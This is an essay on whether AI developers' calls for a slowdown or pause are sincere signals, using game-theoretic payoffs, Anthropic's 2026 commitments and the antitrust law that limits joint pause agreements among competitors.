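Developers most often claim credit for spending on safety. In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. The company had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners in cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. If so, it was a real sunk cost. But a company that thought extinction was a fantasy might also have waited, to keep customers from using its product to break into banks. Amodei also said that competitors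 sometimes win customers by pointing to Anthropic's strict biological safeguards. Outsiders can check lost customers more easily than a lost lead, but these losses too are mainly evidence of how seriously the company takes misuse.

The less likely a developer is to have to keep a conditional promise, the less it can expect to lose by making one. The firm that prefers the race would lose about 2.1 in a joint pause. If it saw a 1% chance that its rivals would meet its conditions, promising to pause would reduce its expected payoff by about 0.02, and it could gain far more than that in goodwill. A promise is a better test of sincerity if the developer names the rivals, defines stopping and sets a date. When Anthropic made its conditional offer in June, it acknowledged that a credible pause needs terms for what starts it, what ends it and who judges, but it did not specify them.

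In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He may have meant a pause that left authoritarian states free to continue, which would be consistent with the June offer. But a rival that wanted to accept the offer would now have reason to ask whether it still stood.

A developer that plans to cheat has the most to lose from inspection, so accepting it is a good signal of sincerity in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators, as he promised in September. The evaluators will reassure rivals only if they can report what they find soon enough for a rival to respond. In chicken, a developer that had made itself unable to stop would welcome inspectors, because it would want its rival to know that it couldn't stop.

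Accepting liability, unlike issuing a warning, is evidence that a developer trusts its own system, just as a seller's guarantee is evidence that the seller trusts a used car. If developers must pay F when their systems cause a disaster that people survive, one that privately puts the risk at 5% can expect to pay 0.05F. One that believes its own warnings and puts the risk at 20% can expect to pay 0.2F, four times as much. Accepting liability would therefore support a developer's claim to be the safest builder, but would undermine a claim that nobody knows how to build safely.

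A developer's private beliefs about the risk matter much less to how much it loses by sharing the prize. Giving up half the prize reduces a lone winner's expected payoff by 4.75 at a 5% risk and by 4 at 20%. The loss depends mainly on the developer's motive. A developer that races mainly to keep a more dangerous rival from winning loses little that it cares about, while one that races for profit loses a great deal. The deposits and windfall clauses that Tan proposes are meant to change the race, so they could be good policy even where they are poor signals.

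### Why a leader may want everyone to slow down

A market leader can profit from a joint slowdown even if AI is safe. Suppose the leader earns 10 a year and its rival earns 6. Each spends 5 a year on its next model, and there is a 20% chance each year that the rival overtakes the leader and they swap places. If an agreement cuts each company's research spending to 3 and keeps them in the same order for a year, the leader saves 2 and avoids an expected loss of 0.8, for a total gain of 2.8. The rival also saves 2 but gives up an expected gain of 0.8, which leaves it 1.2 better off, so both would sign even if neither was worried about catastrophe.

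The leader's support is therefore informative only if the terms reduce its payoff by more than 2.8. The leader could agree to let its rival catch up before the slowdown began, or to stop using its best model for research, as Jeremy Howard proposed. A leader that didn't fear a catastrophe would refuse such terms.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists other commercial motives. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. A slowdown would give companies time to recover their spending on existing models and a respectable explanation if progress stalled. It might also put off stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

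Support for binding law raises the same suspicion. In June, Amodei called for compulsory tests for dangers that included biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that his fears suited his business. His November outline of a law adds embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Speed limits would burden a leading developer more than paperwork would, but how much more depends on how strict the limits are.

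The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), points out that AI companies have combined their warnings with requests for their own regulator, a federal law overriding state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. A company that backs a weak federal law in place of stronger state laws gives up nothing. A company's support for a law is better evidence of sincerity if the law would add to the rules the company already faces.

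Anthropic has already adopted one limit on its own pace, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. If, as Häggström supposes, dangerous self-improvement takes six more generations of models, the waits add up to 12 weeks. Amodei calls the rule a small first step and an experiment. Anthropic adopted it without waiting for anyone else, so it is more than talk, but the wait is short enough that an insincere company could easily accept it too.

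### Pausing alone as a signal

In autumn 2026 the writer Scott Alexander criticised people who say that developers should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He called their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this argument, a global pause would be best but probably will not happen, so humanity's chances may depend on careful companies having the lead, which they would lose if they stopped or if their most worried employees resigned. Mowshowitz considers the first part of this argument Alexander's strongest point, but he expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help even without a global pause.

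Alexander's fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for the careful companies to race ahead, pause at the most dangerous moment, and use their lead to make their AI safe. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans for winning the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". It is also a bad plan for anyone who needs to convince a rival, because until the final pause, a company following it behaves exactly like one that never means to pause. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks that Anthropic is following such a plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. If that is right, the first good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity would come very late.

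The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited version. One leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would move the staff to safety work and products instead of laying them off, and resume training if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

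Limiting the pause makes it much more attractive to a sincere developer. In the stag hunt with a 20% risk, pausing alone permanently lowers the developer's payoff by 8 compared with a joint race, while persuading the rival to join raises it by 18. A permanent pause is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is at least 31% likely to follow. If a limited pause lowers the payoff by a tenth as much, a chance of about 4% is enough.

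A shorter pause is also easier for an insincere developer to copy. A developer that privately puts the risk at 5% and plans to cheat would try the same short pause if the chance of its rival following were above about 9%. If that chance were 30%, the pause would deter this developer only if it lost at least 43% as much as it would from a permanent pause. A sincere developer would still accept a loss of up to 96% of that from a permanent pause. A brief pause is therefore a good way to find out whether rivals are willing to stop, but a longer one is needed to prove that the developer that started it is sincere.

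The main argument against any unilateral pause is that rivals may use the time to gain ground. No developer paused after the open letter of 2023, and Anthropic cited the same fear when it withdrew its promise to pause. Refusing to pause unilaterally is strong evidence of insincerity only if the developer claims to be in the fatal game, where pausing is the dominant strategy. Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He therefore does not claim to be in that game, though he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

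Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to begin with a pause in AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks that safety needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

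### When competitors may agree to slow down

A company in the United States can lawfully pause by itself, but agreeing with its competitors to pause may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

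The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact carries the most risk. Under an intermediate scheme, each company would sign a separate contract with an auditor, who would test its models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause credible to rivals, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement.

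Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

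In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right, because companies can admit evaluators and improve their own safeguards under existing law, while jointly limiting their speed is legally much riskier. An American waiver would not protect them in other jurisdictions, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

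Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They say that an agreement to improve products more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, their complaint contains no leaked documents and alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. They do not allege that the companies' fears are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

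Congress seems unlikely to grant an antitrust exemption soon. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to it. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver. This difference is relevant to judging sincerity, because a company that wants only to discuss safety does not need immunity for anything else.

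In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose ways to hold safety talks without an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the government. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if officials could excuse a restraint on competition because it made AI safer, they would soon excuse other restraints for whatever social goal was fashionable.

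The critics are right that antitrust law does not explain everything, since it does not stop a company from pausing alone, opening its laboratory to inspectors or supporting strict legislation. But how quickly subscribers sued suggests that fear of the law is more than a pretext for avoiding a joint limit.

### Offers that may be illegal to accept

Rivals would normally test an offer to stop by accepting it. But if accepting might be illegal, a rival may refuse only because its lawyers advised it to. An insincere company can expect that refusal, so it can make a generous offer with little fear of having to honour it. A sincere developer may keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit, and so look as if it does not want an agreement.

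The suit also means that a company that keeps publicly calling for a slowdown now risks triple damages. Its support is therefore no longer pure cheap talk, though it is a weak signal of sincerity if the company's lawyers expect to win.

A company could make its offer easier to test by publishing the exact terms and asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge the arrangement. Several of the Chamber's experts suggested such letters. A letter would not protect the companies from lawsuits by subscribers or state attorneys general, but requesting one would take little effort, and a company that blamed the law without asking would look less sincere.

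Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at specified levels of capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. He does not expect such a statute soon, but a company can still endorse one today, with thresholds its own next model might cross.
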